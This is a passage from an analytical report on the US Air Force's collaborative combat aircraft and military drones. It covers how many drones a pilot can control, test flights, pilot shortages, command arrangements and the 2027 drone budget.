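The strongest official support for a high ratio came from Major General Joseph Kunkel, the Air Force's director of force design, at an online event on 28 January 2025. He said the Air Force had expected small ratios but was finding that "it's bigger than we thought". He also said that "simple autonomy, simple algorithms, a little bit of AI sprinkled in" had worked in practice, although the Air Force had expected the aircraft to need very sophisticated artificial intelligence. This simpler approach had reduced the pilots' workload enough for them to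 use the aircraft effectively. Kunkel said the exact number of CCAs a fighter could team with remained classified.

Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes these findings to testing and simulations. Neither CCA prototype had flown by then, so any flight tests must have used other aircraft. Everything an outsider would need to judge the claim is also secret, including what the simulated enemy did and what counted as using the aircraft effectively. The statement is evidence only that, in some set of simulations, Air Force pilots coped with more aircraft than the small number expected. It does not support Lockheed's figure of eight, even though Taiclet repeated it to investors the same day.

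A fighter pilot also has less time for supervision than the operator in the fan-out calculations, who had nothing else to do. That operator could supervise eight aircraft with 15-second checks if each aircraft could be left alone for 105 seconds. If flying and fighting take half the pilot's time, each check effectively takes 30 seconds, and each of the eight aircraft has to operate alone for 210 seconds. At 270 metres a second, it would fly about 57 kilometres between checks. Simple software could handle that if the job is also simple, such as holding a position or patrolling an area.

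Nearly two years later, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the senior military officer in the Air Force office that buys its weapons, sounded much less confident. At a training and simulation conference on 1 December 2026, he said that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators in general. With CCAs, he said, one person would receive data from every available sensor and have to decide where to point, what to shoot and what to go after. He warned that if the Air Force was not careful, it would "risk drowning people in the data" once it had connected everything.

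The two generals were mostly talking about different work, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Kunkel was talking about how many aircraft a pilot can direct and how capable their software has to be. Cropsey was worried about understanding what the aircraft find. A pilot might easily send six CCAs to six places and then be unable to make sense of all the radar contacts they send back.

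Simple autonomy may make Cropsey's problem worse. According to Rosenberg's 2024 article, the first CCAs are supposed to pass sensor data to a crewed aircraft, where the pilot selects the target, and then fire their own missiles while the fighter stays well back. The CCAs need little judgement because the pilot supplies it, so each one added to the formation gives the pilot more contacts to examine and more shots to consider.

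The two accounts would conflict if Kunkel's pilots had received all the data that Cropsey has in mind and had coped with it anyway, but the public record doesn't show whether they did. Cropsey had the advantage of speaking after a year of flights with actual CCAs, though he cited no experiment either, and he was warning about what might happen once the Air Force connects everything. In December 2026, the service's own buyers did not regard the workload problem as solved.

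Cropsey's answer was to make the pilot's decisions simple. He compared the cockpit to a phone, an immensely complex device that anyone can use because the complexity is hidden. The comparison is imperfect because someone who opens the wrong app notices at once and loses a second or two, whereas a pilot shown a clean symbol marked "enemy" cannot tell from the symbol that it is wrong. When complexity is hidden, the software and its designers determine what the pilot sees, which gives them some of the effective authority over the decision to fire.

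Aircraft designers have faced the problem of an overloaded pilot before. *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations*, a Mitchell Institute study (Penney, 2022), gives the example of the F-4, a 1960s fighter with an unusually powerful radar. The F-4's engineers feared that one person could not fly the aircraft, interpret the radar and launch missiles at the same time, so they added a second cockpit for someone to manage the sensors and weapons. Better displays and computers later allowed a single pilot to do both jobs in the F-15, which replaced the F-4, and the F-22 also has a single seat. The example can support either general, since technology eventually removed the need for the second person, but only after a generation of fighters had carried one.

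### Tablets in the cockpit

So far, fighter pilots have usually controlled drones with a touchscreen tablet. In the October 2025 flight that TWZ describes, the F-22 pilot entered an order on a tablet. A computing module added to the F-22, designed to accept new software easily, passed the order to an L3Harris radio, which sent it to a matching radio on the drone. The drone's mission autonomy software then determined how to carry out the order.

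The pilot gives the drone orders rather than steering it. In a later flight at Edwards Air Force Base in California, an F-22 pilot had no joystick for the drone. BoltFlight's *U.S. Air Force Demonstrates F-22 and MQ-20 Avenger Manned-Unmanned Teaming* lists what the pilot asked it to do: perform coordinated manoeuvres, fly to set points on a map, patrol an area and engage an airborne threat. A patrol order might occupy the drone for half an hour, and the pilot can correct a slightly misplaced patrol area later, but an order to engage a threat commits the drone to an attack.

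People who have worked with tablets don't like them. Michael Atwood, a vice president at General Atomics, tried one in a jet and found it "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone operate its weapons, while also keeping track of another aircraft in space and time. His account is useful because his company makes such systems and had no commercial reason to criticize them. Clark said that a tablet may be the quickest way to begin experimenting but "may not be the end state".

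The main reason for using a tablet anyway is convenience. In 2022 Steve Fino and Jason Clark, two retired officers working on drone control at the defence company Raytheon, told TWZ that handing the pilot a tablet is much faster than changing the fighter's operational flight program, the software that runs its displays and weapons. Fino conceded that pilots don't want another thing in the cockpit to look at. Penney recommends building the controls fully into the flight program, so that the drones appear on the displays the pilot already uses.

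Raytheon was also trying voice commands. Fino thought this was easier than building a household voice assistant, because fighter pilots already talk to each other in a small vocabulary set out in a tactics manual. He expected trouble when a pilot gets excited in a dogfight and uses the wrong words, or when the radio connection is poor. Speech would let pilots give orders without using their eyes or hands, but it would help less when they have to compare radar contacts before choosing a target.

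Fino's colleague wanted working with CCAs to take no more effort than leading human wingmen. This is a sensible standard, and it suggests why three CCAs per pilot is an attractive ratio, since the leader of a four-aircraft formation already leads three other pilots. But a human wingman notices things the leader has missed, questions orders that make no sense and can take over the formation if the leader is shot down. Three CCAs without these abilities would leave more work to the leader, and so would be harder to lead than three people.

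In a different concept from Lockheed in 2022, the drones would run largely by themselves and prompt the pilot only when they needed an answer to a tactical question. This makes a ratio of eight drones per pilot more plausible, since the pilot gives few orders and spends little time watching. It also means that the software decides which questions to raise, and the pilot cannot overrule choices it makes without asking.

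### One pilot and one drone

The first publicly known flight in which an F-22 pilot controlled a drone was on 21 October 2025 over the Nevada Test and Training Range. The drone was an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet that stands in for a CCA in experiments. The pilot directed this single drone through what the company called a "hypothetical mission".

General Atomics paid for the flight from its own research budget while it was competing for the CCA production contract. Defense One reports that, after General Atomics's announcement, Lockheed said its Skunk Works had "led and orchestrated" the demonstration. The Lockheed Martin (2025) press release presents the flight as proof that the pilot of a single-seat aircraft can command drones through a simple interface. The flight is good evidence that the radios and software worked together. However, the companies announced no measurement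 of the pilot's workload, and only one drone flew, so the pilot did not have to divide attention between drones.

The flight at Edwards, which Military Times (2026) mentioned on 23 February, again paired an F-22 with an MQ-20. The orders were more varied this time and included engaging a threat. Because the drill used only one drone, it could show that the drone received a pilot's instructions and responded sensibly, but not how a pilot would divide attention among several. The FQ-42 itself was at an earlier stage. In a test reported at the same time, a prototype carried out commands for more than four hours under a ground operator's control.

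Photographs of F-35s flying beside CCAs have drawn attention. An F-35A flew in formation with a prototype FQ-44 in July 2026, and Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, reported in September that the other CCA model was doing the same, with teaming trials still to come. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, notes that the crewed fighters did not control the drones on these flights. The flights tested whether the aircraft could fly safely near each other, a necessary step that does not show how many drones one pilot can control.

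In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot controlled a real CCA, an FQ-44, from the cockpit in the Air Force's own test. Anduril had already tried this kind of control in software simulations, then with the actual electronics connected to a simulation, and then on the aircraft itself. D'Urso quotes the Air Force as saying that the pilot gave orders to "a single YFQ-44A", whose software flew the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks. The FQ-44's live-fire trial was a separate event. Earlier evidence came from a stand-in drone, while the October flight used one of the aircraft the Air Force is buying, but the ratio of one drone to one pilot had not changed in a year.

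Fino made an earlier, higher claim in 2022, when he told TWZ that a single pilot had been "essentially controlling four UAVs in a combat-relevant mission", using BQM-34S Firebees, which are jet-powered target drones. He would not name the customer and gave no results, and "essentially" could allow for considerable help from other people or a script. The claim makes four drones per pilot plausible as an experiment, but it is weak evidence about combat.

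Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reports a later demonstration, announced in November, in which Shield AI's mission autonomy program, Hivemind, flew several CCAs in a "multi-ship" formation and used tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range. If software can keep a group of CCAs together, a pilot might be able to task the group as a single unit, as the swarm commander did in DARPA's trials, at least until the aircraft had to split up.

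The next evidence should come from Emerald Flag, a test exercise in Florida that concentrates on networks and command and control. On 3 December 2026 Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, reported that two FQ-42 and two FQ-44 prototypes had flown there from Nevada, a distance of about 1,785 miles. No results are available yet. The Air Force had sent no CCAs to an exercise of this size before. (Boeing's MQ-28 took part in another large exercise, Valiant Shield, earlier in 2026, but it is an Australian project outside the Air Force's programme.)

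Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, who directs operations at the Air Force unit that experiments with CCAs, said in September that the CCAs would join older and newer fighters in a practice attack on an enemy's air power. They would go through the whole chain of steps live for the first time. "It'll be small", he said. He wanted to find out whether the radio and the button a pilot presses to say "target" work. He also hoped pilots would begin to trust the aircraft.

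*Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Kendall made a similar point in July, saying that people need experience from exercises and simulations before they can trust such machines. Trust directly affects the control ratio, because a pilot who doubts a CCA will keep checking on it and have less time for the others. Too much trust is also dangerous, because the pilot may manage more aircraft only by overlooking their mistakes.

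Four CCAs are in Florida, so Emerald Flag cannot test more than four per pilot unless simulated aircraft join them. Bartlett did not say how many each pilot would control. If one F-22 pilot directs all four, that will be the highest ratio publicly reported for these aircraft. If each CCA has its own controller, the exercise will test the radios and the "target" button in more realistic conditions than before, but the ratio will still be one to one, as it was in October.

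## Too few pilots and operators, and who else could take control

The Air Force is already short of fighter pilots, and directing CCAs gives them a second job. When it had too few drone pilots, it tried having them control more aircraft, with limited success. It is also considering having people outside fighters control CCAs.

### How many pilots are missing

In September 2026 the Air Force had 2,407 fewer pilots than it wanted, according to an Air Force release cited in *Air Force on track to graduate 1,500 new pilots this fiscal year* (Stassis, 2026). In April the vice chief of staff, General John Lamontagne, had given a House subcommittee a figure of 2,470 (*Current Readiness of the Joint Force*, Lamontagne, 2026). The two numbers have the same digits in a different order, so one may be a misprint. Either way, the shortage was roughly 2,400 and barely changed over the summer.

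The last official count of missing fighter pilots is older than the 2026 total. Flying's *Air Force Pilot Shortage Could Send Some to Noncombat Roles* quotes an Air Force memo that put the overall shortage at 1,848 pilots, including 1,142 fighter pilots. Air Force Times (2025) gives matching figures for 2024. Fighter pilots then made up 62 per cent of the shortage. The same share of the 2026 total would be nearly 1,500, but nothing public shows that the share has stayed the same. Lamontagne called the fighter shortage "acute" but gave no number. The figure of 1,000 in the headline of Simple Flying's *Why The US Air Force Is Short 1,000 Fighter Pilots* (2026) is not an official count.

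Some outsiders think the official totals are too low. John Venable of the Mitchell Institute puts the number of open pilot posts at 4,000, about twice the official figure, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Many pilots in US Air Force below minimum sortie requirement for combat*. He calls his number anecdotal, so it casts some doubt on the official count but can't replace it.

Drone crews are harder to count because the 2026 totals do not separate drone pilots from other pilots. Brigadier General Michael Koscheski, who led a task force on the shortage, gave a combined figure in *Finding Answers*, an older interview in Airman magazine. He said the Air Force was about 2,000 pilots short, counting drone pilots. Fighters had the most acute shortage, but the drone field was also short.

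The Air Force has increased pilot training by sending students to civilian flight schools first, so they now start military flying with about 120 hours in the air instead of 30. It expected to graduate 1,500 new pilots in the year to September 2026, a goal it had pursued for years. But *Air Force: Pilot Shortage Could Last 20 Years* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Clark Quinn, who runs the training command, expects the shortage to take 15 or 20 years to close. Much of the shortage is in staff jobs for experienced officers, which new graduates cannot fill. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, it takes about five years and $3 million to $11 million to develop a fighter pilot who can lead combat missions.

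The problem also predates the CCA programme. About a decade ago, Air Force Magazine reported that the Air Force was short of 511 fighter pilots and expected the shortfall to pass 700, or 20 per cent of its 3,500 fighter-pilot posts, within the year. RAND (2015), a research organisation that works for the Air Force, had already found that the service wanted more fighter pilots than it could train and give their first operational experience, particularly for non-flying staff jobs.

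A shortage of pilots in staff jobs affects the next day's flying less than a shortage in cockpits, but experienced pilots in those jobs help write tactics and decide what new aircraft must be able to do. If the jobs stay unfilled while the Air Force introduces CCAs, engineers and contractors will probably settle more of the questions that a pilot would otherwise have answered, such as which warnings appear on the tablet.

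### One pilot for several Predators

The Air Force had earlier tried one-to-many control, which it called multi-aircraft control, because a single drone patrol needed so many people.

Keeping one Predator or Reaper over an area day and night would take at least 4.2 two-person crews if each crew could spend 40 of the week's 168 hours at the controls. Crews also have to attend briefings, train and take leave, and other crews near the patrol area handle take-off and landing. In the Predator years the Air Force planned on about ten crews, or twenty people, for each continuous patrol. It also needed about four aircraft, since some would always be travelling or under repair while one was on station.

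Most of the people needed to keep a drone in the air never touch the controls. In 2011, the Air Force counted 168 people needed to keep a single Predator in the air for 24 hours, including mechanics and the analysts who study its video. That figure is old, and the Reaper is a bigger aircraft, so it is only a rough guide to the number of people a patrol needs today.

Demand for drone patrols rose quickly during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the Air Force ran short of pilots to fly them. Much of a patrol is uneventful, with the aircraft travelling to its area or circling over it, so the Air Force introduced a ground station from which one pilot could control up to four Predators. Sensor operators still had to watch the cameras. If one aircraft had to do something demanding, such as attack a target, another pilot could take it over. The Air Force's 2009 long-term plan for drones presented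 multi-aircraft control as a way to fly more patrols with fewer pilots.

The Air Force used the arrangement with Predators on a limited scale, but it never became the normal way to fly them. The Predator retired in 2018, and each Reaper in the air still has its own crew.

One reason may be that multi-aircraft control saved few people overall. Four continuous patrols would need about 40 pilots with one pilot per aircraft, and about 10 if one pilot could always handle all four. That saves 30 pilots, but the four patrols occupy 672 people, so the total falls by less than 5 per cent. The real saving would be smaller because spare pilots would have to be on hand to take over an aircraft in trouble. The workload peaks in the 2011 model suggest why those spare pilots were needed. Multi-aircraft control made sense only because the Air Force was short of pilots in particular.

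### Does the shortage explain one-to-many control?

A pilot shortage largely explains multi-aircraft control of Predators, but it explains CCAs less well. The Air Force wants CCAs because they add aircraft and missiles to a formation for much less than more fighters would cost. They do not free fighter pilots for other work, because they fly in addition to crewed aircraft and take some of the pilots' attention.

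Because of the shortage, the Air Force could not easily give each CCA its own pilot, as it does with the Reaper, even if tests show that a fighter pilot can manage only one CCA well. Dedicated pilots for the 500 CCAs planned for 2032 would require 500 more pilots, equal to a third of the Air Force's 2026 graduating class, not counting relief crews.

A shortage of fighter pilots also limits how many CCAs the force can control from the cockpit. Suppose a base has 40 fighters and 80 CCAs ready to fly, and the plan gives each pilot two CCAs. If the base is 20 per cent short of pilots, it can launch 32 fighters, whose pilots can direct 64 CCAs. The commander can leave the other 16 CCAs on the ground or give half of the pilots a third one each. In the second case, the shortage raises the actual control ratio that day, even though nobody has changed the official one.

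The shortage in the example is worse than the public evidence supports, because much of the real gap is in staff jobs and a front-line base may have most of its pilots. But those pilots also need time to practise. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, wants fighter pilots to fly three times a week, according to Lamontagne, and learning to direct CCAs will compete with everything else they need to rehearse on those flights.

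Better software could let the same number of pilots direct more aircraft. At a February 2026 conference panel, Colonel Helfrich, the Air Force's fighter buyer, described how pilots' preferences changed as they used the CCA controls in simulators. At first they wanted every piece of information and control over every small action. After watching the software do a task hundreds of times, they asked to see less and began giving orders more like the plays in DARPA's swarm trials. The panel is recorded in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026).

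On the same panel, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen said that the mental burden of managing other aircraft in a formation was still "quite high", although he expected it to fall as the software improved. Jensen commands the Experimental Operations Unit, which the Air Force set up to work out how to use CCAs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New CCA Unit at Beale Won't Be 'Schoolhouse' to Teach Pilots* is more optimistic. It reports that, according to Air Force and industry leaders, experiments show pilots managing up to six CCAs "with relative ease", but it does not describe the experiments. Jensen's account deserves more weight because he was speaking from his unit's work with the aircraft and its controls.

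### Separate squadrons for CCAs

At his Senate confirmation hearing on 9 October 2025, Wilsbach said the Air Force was considering putting CCAs in "their own squadrons" instead of embedding them in existing fighter squadrons. According to DefenseScoop's *Wilsbach: Air Force could stand up independent CCA drone squadrons*, he saw no reason to exclude the part-time Air Force Reserve and Air National Guard. In February 2026, Jensen told the AFA panel that he thought the Air Force had officially labelled the CCA units "autonomous fighter squadrons".

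Fighter pilots could still control CCAs that belong to a separate squadron. The squadron could store, arm and launch the CCAs, and a fighter pilot from another base could take control once they were in the air. Helfrich told the panel that CCAs will not have to take off or land at the same bases as crewed aircraft. This arrangement would let the Air Force send one squadron's CCAs to work with F-22s one day and F-35s another.

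The Air Force has not decided who will serve in these squadrons. Jensen said it was still finding out whether people with existing specialties could do the work or whether it would have to train a new kind of specialist. Lieutenant General David Harris, then head of the Air Force's planning office, had raised the question two years earlier. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will Unmanned Collaborative Combat Aircraft Mean Airmen Need New AFSCs?* (2024), he suggested that the aircraft might require combined jobs, such as "part intel officer, part pilot", or someone who is at once a data analyst, an intelligence specialist and a mechanic. (AFSCs, or Air Force Specialty Codes, are the service's job categories.)

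The Air Force expects to need few CCA operators. In 2025 it announced a CCA readiness unit, with Beale Air Force Base in California as the preferred location. A spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine that its staffing would be "an order of magnitude" below that of traditional fighter or drone units, or about a tenth. Fighter squadrons fly constantly in peacetime to keep their pilots in practice. Because a CCA has no pilot on board, it can sit ready and fly only occasionally, so it needs less refuelling and repair.

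That saving depends on the aircraft staying on the ground. In a war they would fly often, perhaps several times a day, and crews would have to rearm and repair them each time. A unit with a tenth of the usual staff would then need reinforcements or have to launch fewer aircraft. The fighter pilots who direct CCAs also need practice with them, and if the aircraft seldom fly, the pilots will have to do most of it in simulators.

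Jensen expects a CCA to pass through various "touch points" during a flight, with potentially dozens of people interacting with it, rather than stay under one person's control. A ground crew might launch the aircraft and send it to a meeting point, where a fighter pilot takes it over. When that pilot runs low on fuel, another pilot takes the CCA, and a ground crew at a different base lands it. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center in Nevada, likewise warned the panel against thinking of a CCA as a "welded wingman" tied to one fighter.

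Passing control from one person to another makes better use of scarce pilots, since nobody has to watch an aircraft that is waiting or travelling home. But each new controller has to learn where the CCA is, what it has been told to do and what it has already seen. People can also easily miss a problem during a handover, and missed problems were the main cause of delay in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. For a few seconds, both people may believe that the other has control. With dozens of people involved, it will sometimes be hard to establish afterwards who had the authority to stop an attack and who had the chance.

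### Cockpit or command centre

If control can move, someone has to decide who should have it at each point. *Cockpit or Command Center?*, a paper by a researcher and three serving colonels for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, treats the choice as a trade-off. A pilot close to the fight can respond faster to unexpected events, while staff in a command centre can see the whole campaign and concentrate aircraft where they matter most.

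The main command centre is the Combined Air Operations Center, where staff choose targets and assign aircraft to them in a daily order. Between this centre and the pilots, battle managers aboard an AWACS, a large radar aircraft, direct other aircraft. Soldiers near the front can also direct air strikes, as joint terminal attack controllers do now. The CSIS paper considers several kinds of mission and assigns the CCAs differently in each.

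| Mission | Who should direct the CCAs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting enemy fighters and attacking air defences | The pilot leading the formation | The enemy's moves change the situation too quickly |
| Defending a large area against aircraft and missiles | An air defence commander, in an AWACS or on the ground | CCAs have to work with ships and missile batteries |
| Planned strikes on supply routes and depots | A command centre | The strikes need careful target selection and timing |
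| Searching an area for mobile targets | The pilot leading the formation | Nobody knows in advance where the targets will be |
| Supporting troops in battle | A controller on the ground with the troops | The controller can follow the ground battle as it changes |

One example in the paper supports giving control to the pilot. Two F-35s, each with four CCAs, meet more enemy fighters than expected. The leader orders the CCAs to jam and harass the enemy while the F-35s pull back and consult an AWACS or the command centre. The leader could lose an aircraft while waiting for someone hundreds of miles away to understand the situation and give the same order.

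Another example supports central control. F-35s and CCAs are looking for enemy aircraft when the command post learns that an enemy squadron is heading for a valuable American aircraft hundreds of miles away. The command post overrides the F-35 pilots and sends the CCAs to protect that aircraft, leaving the F-35s to carry on alone at greater risk. The pilots would be unlikely to give up their CCAs voluntarily, and they might not know about the other threat.

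An operator at a desk also doesn't have to fly and fight while controlling the other aircraft. In the earlier example, the limit of eight aircraft falls to four if those tasks lengthen each of a pilot's checks to 30 seconds (105 / 30 + 1, rounded down). Moving the job out of the cockpit could therefore double the control ratio without better software.

The CSIS recommendations are reasoned judgements about invented campaigns. CSIS tested no controllers and deliberately left the enemy abstract. It also assumed that both sides could still support their forces from space and through computer networks after a month of war. That assumption matters more for a distant command centre than for a pilot, because the centre's orders have to reach the CCA over long-range links that the enemy will try to jam. If the links fail, the centre may still have formal authority over the aircraft but be unable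 to direct them.

Some of the paper's examples also involve more CCAs than anyone has shown a pilot can manage, including one fighter flying with ten and ten fighters flying with a hundred. Ten per fighter is above even Lockheed's figure of eight, and the paper gives no workload evidence for it. It does recommend testing different cockpit controls under realistic stress and running war games to test control from command posts. The general argument is persuasive without the high ratios. Different missions need different controllers, so a single control ratio for the whole programme would be of very little use to commanders.

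### Laptops at Edwards and Creech

In two exercises in 2026, Jensen's Experimental Operations Unit used its own personnel to show how people on the ground might run CCAs. Jensen, a Reaper pilot by background, built up the unit with an F-35 pilot, so it began with experience of flying both remotely and from the cockpit.

The first took place in April at Edwards Air Force Base in California with Anduril's YFQ-44A. Jensen says in the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that the person controlling the prototype on every flight was "a warfighter, not an engineer or test pilot". The aim was to practise launching and supporting a CCA as a unit might in wartime.

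The most detailed account is Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. Operators used a rugged laptop to load the mission plan, start the aircraft's automatic taxi and take-off, and send it new orders in flight. After landing, they used the same laptop to handle the aircraft's data and run checks. The main ground equipment was Menace-T, an Anduril system that combines communications and computing and does not need a large permanent building. Neither the laptop nor Menace-T appears in the Air Force's own accounts, so these details probably come from Anduril, whose blog post the magazine cites for the dates, 5 to 12 April.

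Anduril said the aircraft needed only "a handful" of maintainers with a few days of training, far fewer people than a traditional drone. The Air Force published no number. A photograph in the U.S. Air Force article *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026) shows Anduril technicians working on the aircraft beside Airmen, and it is unclear whether the "handful" includes the company's own staff. The article also describes a "wing-wide effort" by the base's test wing to provide infrastructure, manage radio frequencies and adapt the airfield. A squadron at a remote airstrip would have to bring those people or do without their help.

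The second exercise took place later in the year at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, long a centre for Air Force drone operations. Both CCA models took part, but the public details are about Anduril's YFQ-44A and come mostly from Anduril, by way of Air Data News. Personnel in several locations gave the aircraft its tasks at different stages of a mission. Operational personnel also directly supervised daily autonomous missions for the first time. The aircraft flew for a week, more than once a day on several days. Air Force personnel took over more of the refuelling, arming and repair from contractors than they had at Edwards.

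Anduril says spreading control over several locations is meant to reduce the number of people required. It could, if one person at each site looks after many aircraft during one stage of their missions. With only a few aircraft in the air, though, staffing three sites still takes at least three people. The public accounts do not specify how many operators took part in either exercise or whether any of them supervised more than one aircraft at once.

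The exercises still matter for the pilot shortage because people on the ground at Edwards could launch a CCA, give it new orders and bring it back without using any of a fighter pilot's time. If the same people can do that for several CCAs, fighter pilots will have to direct the aircraft only when being nearby helps. The exercises did not establish how well ground operators would do when an enemy is jamming the link or a CCA needs permission to fire.

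### People for thousands of small drones

The Congressional Research Service leaves open how many people Replicator's thousands of drones would need. It also asks how much training those people should have and whether the services would have to reorganise, and notes that some observers want specialised drone branches.

The number of operators a force needs depends on how many drones it flies at once rather than how many it owns. Suppose it owns 3,000 loitering munitions, each of which needs one operator from launch to impact. If it launches 100 at a time, it needs 100 operators on duty. To launch 1,000 together and overwhelm an enemy's defences, it needs 1,000 operators, or software that lets each person direct several munitions. Replicator's planners wanted large numbers of drones partly for mass attacks like this, for which a shortage of operators matters most. Even with such software,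 other people have to transport the drones, charge their batteries and prepare them for launch, as the support team did for the commander with a hundred robots in DARPA's trials.

The Army had already created one drone specialty, 15X, before Hegseth announced the new jobs in autonomous warfare that Vincent reported in September 2026. Soldiers in 15X train as tactical drone specialists at Fort Huachuca in Arizona. Task & Purpose (2026) reports that the classes mix new recruits with experienced soldiers who are changing jobs. 15X soldiers learn to use drones of all sizes but focus on large ones, so they may not end up using most of Replicator's small drones.

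Defense One (2025) describes an Army plan to merge the jobs of drone operator and maintainer into one specialty. Major General Clair Gill, the Army's top aviator, said a drone operator no longer had to be a pilot with "hands on the sticks all the time". The Army wanted software that lets drones take orders, and drones that don't need a whole fire team, usually four soldiers, to launch them. A soldier who can both operate and repair a drone is useful in a small unit, but cannot do both at once. Merging the jobs therefore takes time away from both unless software makes operating easy enough to leave the soldier more time for repairs.

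In October 2026 the Army introduced another job, robotics technician. *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that the technicians will advise commanders on how best to use autonomous systems in operations. In *The real job of the Army's new 'robotics technicians' is constant adaptation* (Tucker, 2026), the head of Special Forces training argues that autonomy on the battlefield demands more than drone pilots and mechanics. A technician could have considerable authority in practice without formal command, because a commander who has never used a particular drone will usually have to rely on the technician to say how many one soldier can supervise.

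## How budgets push up the number of machines per person

The Pentagon can buy aircraft much faster than it can produce experienced people to control them. If it buys more machines and its staff stays the same size, either some machines stay on the ground or each person must control more of them. This pressure is greater for cheaper machines, because the price of one CCA would buy about ten thousand small attack drones.

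### What aircraft and people cost

In 2025 Air & Space Forces Magazine reported an expected price of $27 million to $30 million per CCA. The price in the June 2026 production contracts is classified. Colonel Helfrich told reporters only that the Air Force was meeting or beating its goal of a third of the price of an F-35, or less than about $30 million, according to the magazine. Shephard Media's *June drone digest* (2026) gives an estimate of $4.5 billion for the first 150 aircraft, but this is based on the old price target, so it doesn't show what the Air Force is paying.

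For comparison, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes $1.707 billion for 14 F-35As, or about $122 million each. A separate line adds $412 million for Air Force F-35s. By those figures, a CCA costs about a quarter as much as a crewed fighter. GAO estimates that developing a fighter pilot who can lead combat missions costs $3 million to $11 million, well below the price of either aircraft, although pay and practice flights add to that every year.

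A CCA is therefore cheap compared with a fighter, but not compared with training a pilot. Suppose the Air Force has $133 million, enough for one F-35A and a pilot at the top of GAO's range. It could buy four CCAs for its existing pilots to direct. If it also trained a new fighter pilot for each CCA, it could afford only three. Sharing pilots saves enough to buy the fourth CCA, but that is not an overwhelming reason to do it.

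Training time is the bigger constraint. GAO estimates that a pilot who starts training in 2027 will be ready to lead combat missions in about 2032, the year by which the Air Force wants 500 CCAs. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the service also wants 500 new drones to succeed the MQ-9. The Air Force does not plan to add people at the same rate. A spokesperson said in 2025 that CCA units would not follow the traditional model of "more aircraft equals more personnel".

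A small drone costs far less than the person who operates it. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the Army announced a $1 billion plan to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years. That is about $2,900 each, and the total is roughly what the Pentagon budgeted for all of Replicator. If a soldier costs $100,000 a year (a round number for illustration), employing one for a year costs about as much as buying 34 drones.

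Launching 1,000 of these drones together takes $2.9 million worth of drones and, with one operator for each, 1,000 soldiers who cost $100 million a year. Software that let each soldier direct five drones would free 800 of those soldiers. The Army would probably keep most of them, so it would not save all of their pay, but it would have roughly another battalion for other work.

Official comparisons of weapons can hide the cost of operators. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) covers what the Pentagon spends on developing and buying weapons, but not their operators' pay. An official who compares two drones by purchase price alone won't notice that one needs five times as many operators. The office buying a drone doesn't pay for its operator, which weakens the pressure to have each operator control more drones. But it also makes it easy to order drones without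 planning for operators, so the units that receive them have to assign more drones to each operator or leave some in storage.

### The $53.6 billion request

In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for "Drone Dominance" in its budget for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. A much smaller programme that is buying the Army's small drones has the same name. The Department of War describes the request as a multi-year investment and divides it into five parts.

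| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed machines and encouraging industry to make more | $16.85 billion | 31% |
| Defending against enemy drones | $14.4 billion | 27% |
| Moving and supplying drones under attack | $13.53 billion | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy: software and controls for machines that work together | $4.5 billion | 8% |
| Force generation: operators, planners, commanders, exercises and upkeep | $4.32 billion | 8% |

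Less than a third of the money would buy machines, including boats, undersea vehicles and ground robots as well as aircraft. The counter-drone money would extend protection to more than 250 sites. The logistics money would pay for leased sites, thousands of container platforms and commercial transport.

The department requested nearly four times as much money for machines as for people and institutions, and slightly more for collaborative autonomy than for force generation. These proportions would make sense if it expects software to let each operator control several machines, or if existing soldiers, whom the Pentagon already pays from another part of the budget, will fly drones alongside their other duties. The request includes neither a control ratio nor the number of operators, so it is unclear which the department expects.

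News reports give several totals for the same plans. The request for DAWG, the group that took over Replicator, is $54.6 billion, including $1 billion from the regular budget. DAWG received $225.9 million in 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists another $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems, including CCAs, which brings the overall figure to about $74 billion. For 2026, the Pentagon sought $16.5 billion for autonomous systems and counter-drone weapons together, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026).

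The Pentagon asked for DAWG's money as research and development funding. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who briefed reporters on the budget, said that such funding can buy equipment but typically not "a large lot of one particular thing". Such funding suits a technology that changes within weeks, but it is also likely to produce small batches of many different machines. A mixed fleet is harder for one person to supervise unless the same software controls all of it.

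### What Congress has done

The Pentagon put all $53.6 billion into a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Jules Hurst, then the acting budget chief, said this gave the department more flexibility over when to spend the money and suited one-off increases and fast-changing technology. Congress first used reconciliation for defence appropriations in 2025, according to Defense One (2026). Republican Senator Susan Collins called the approach a "terrible risk".

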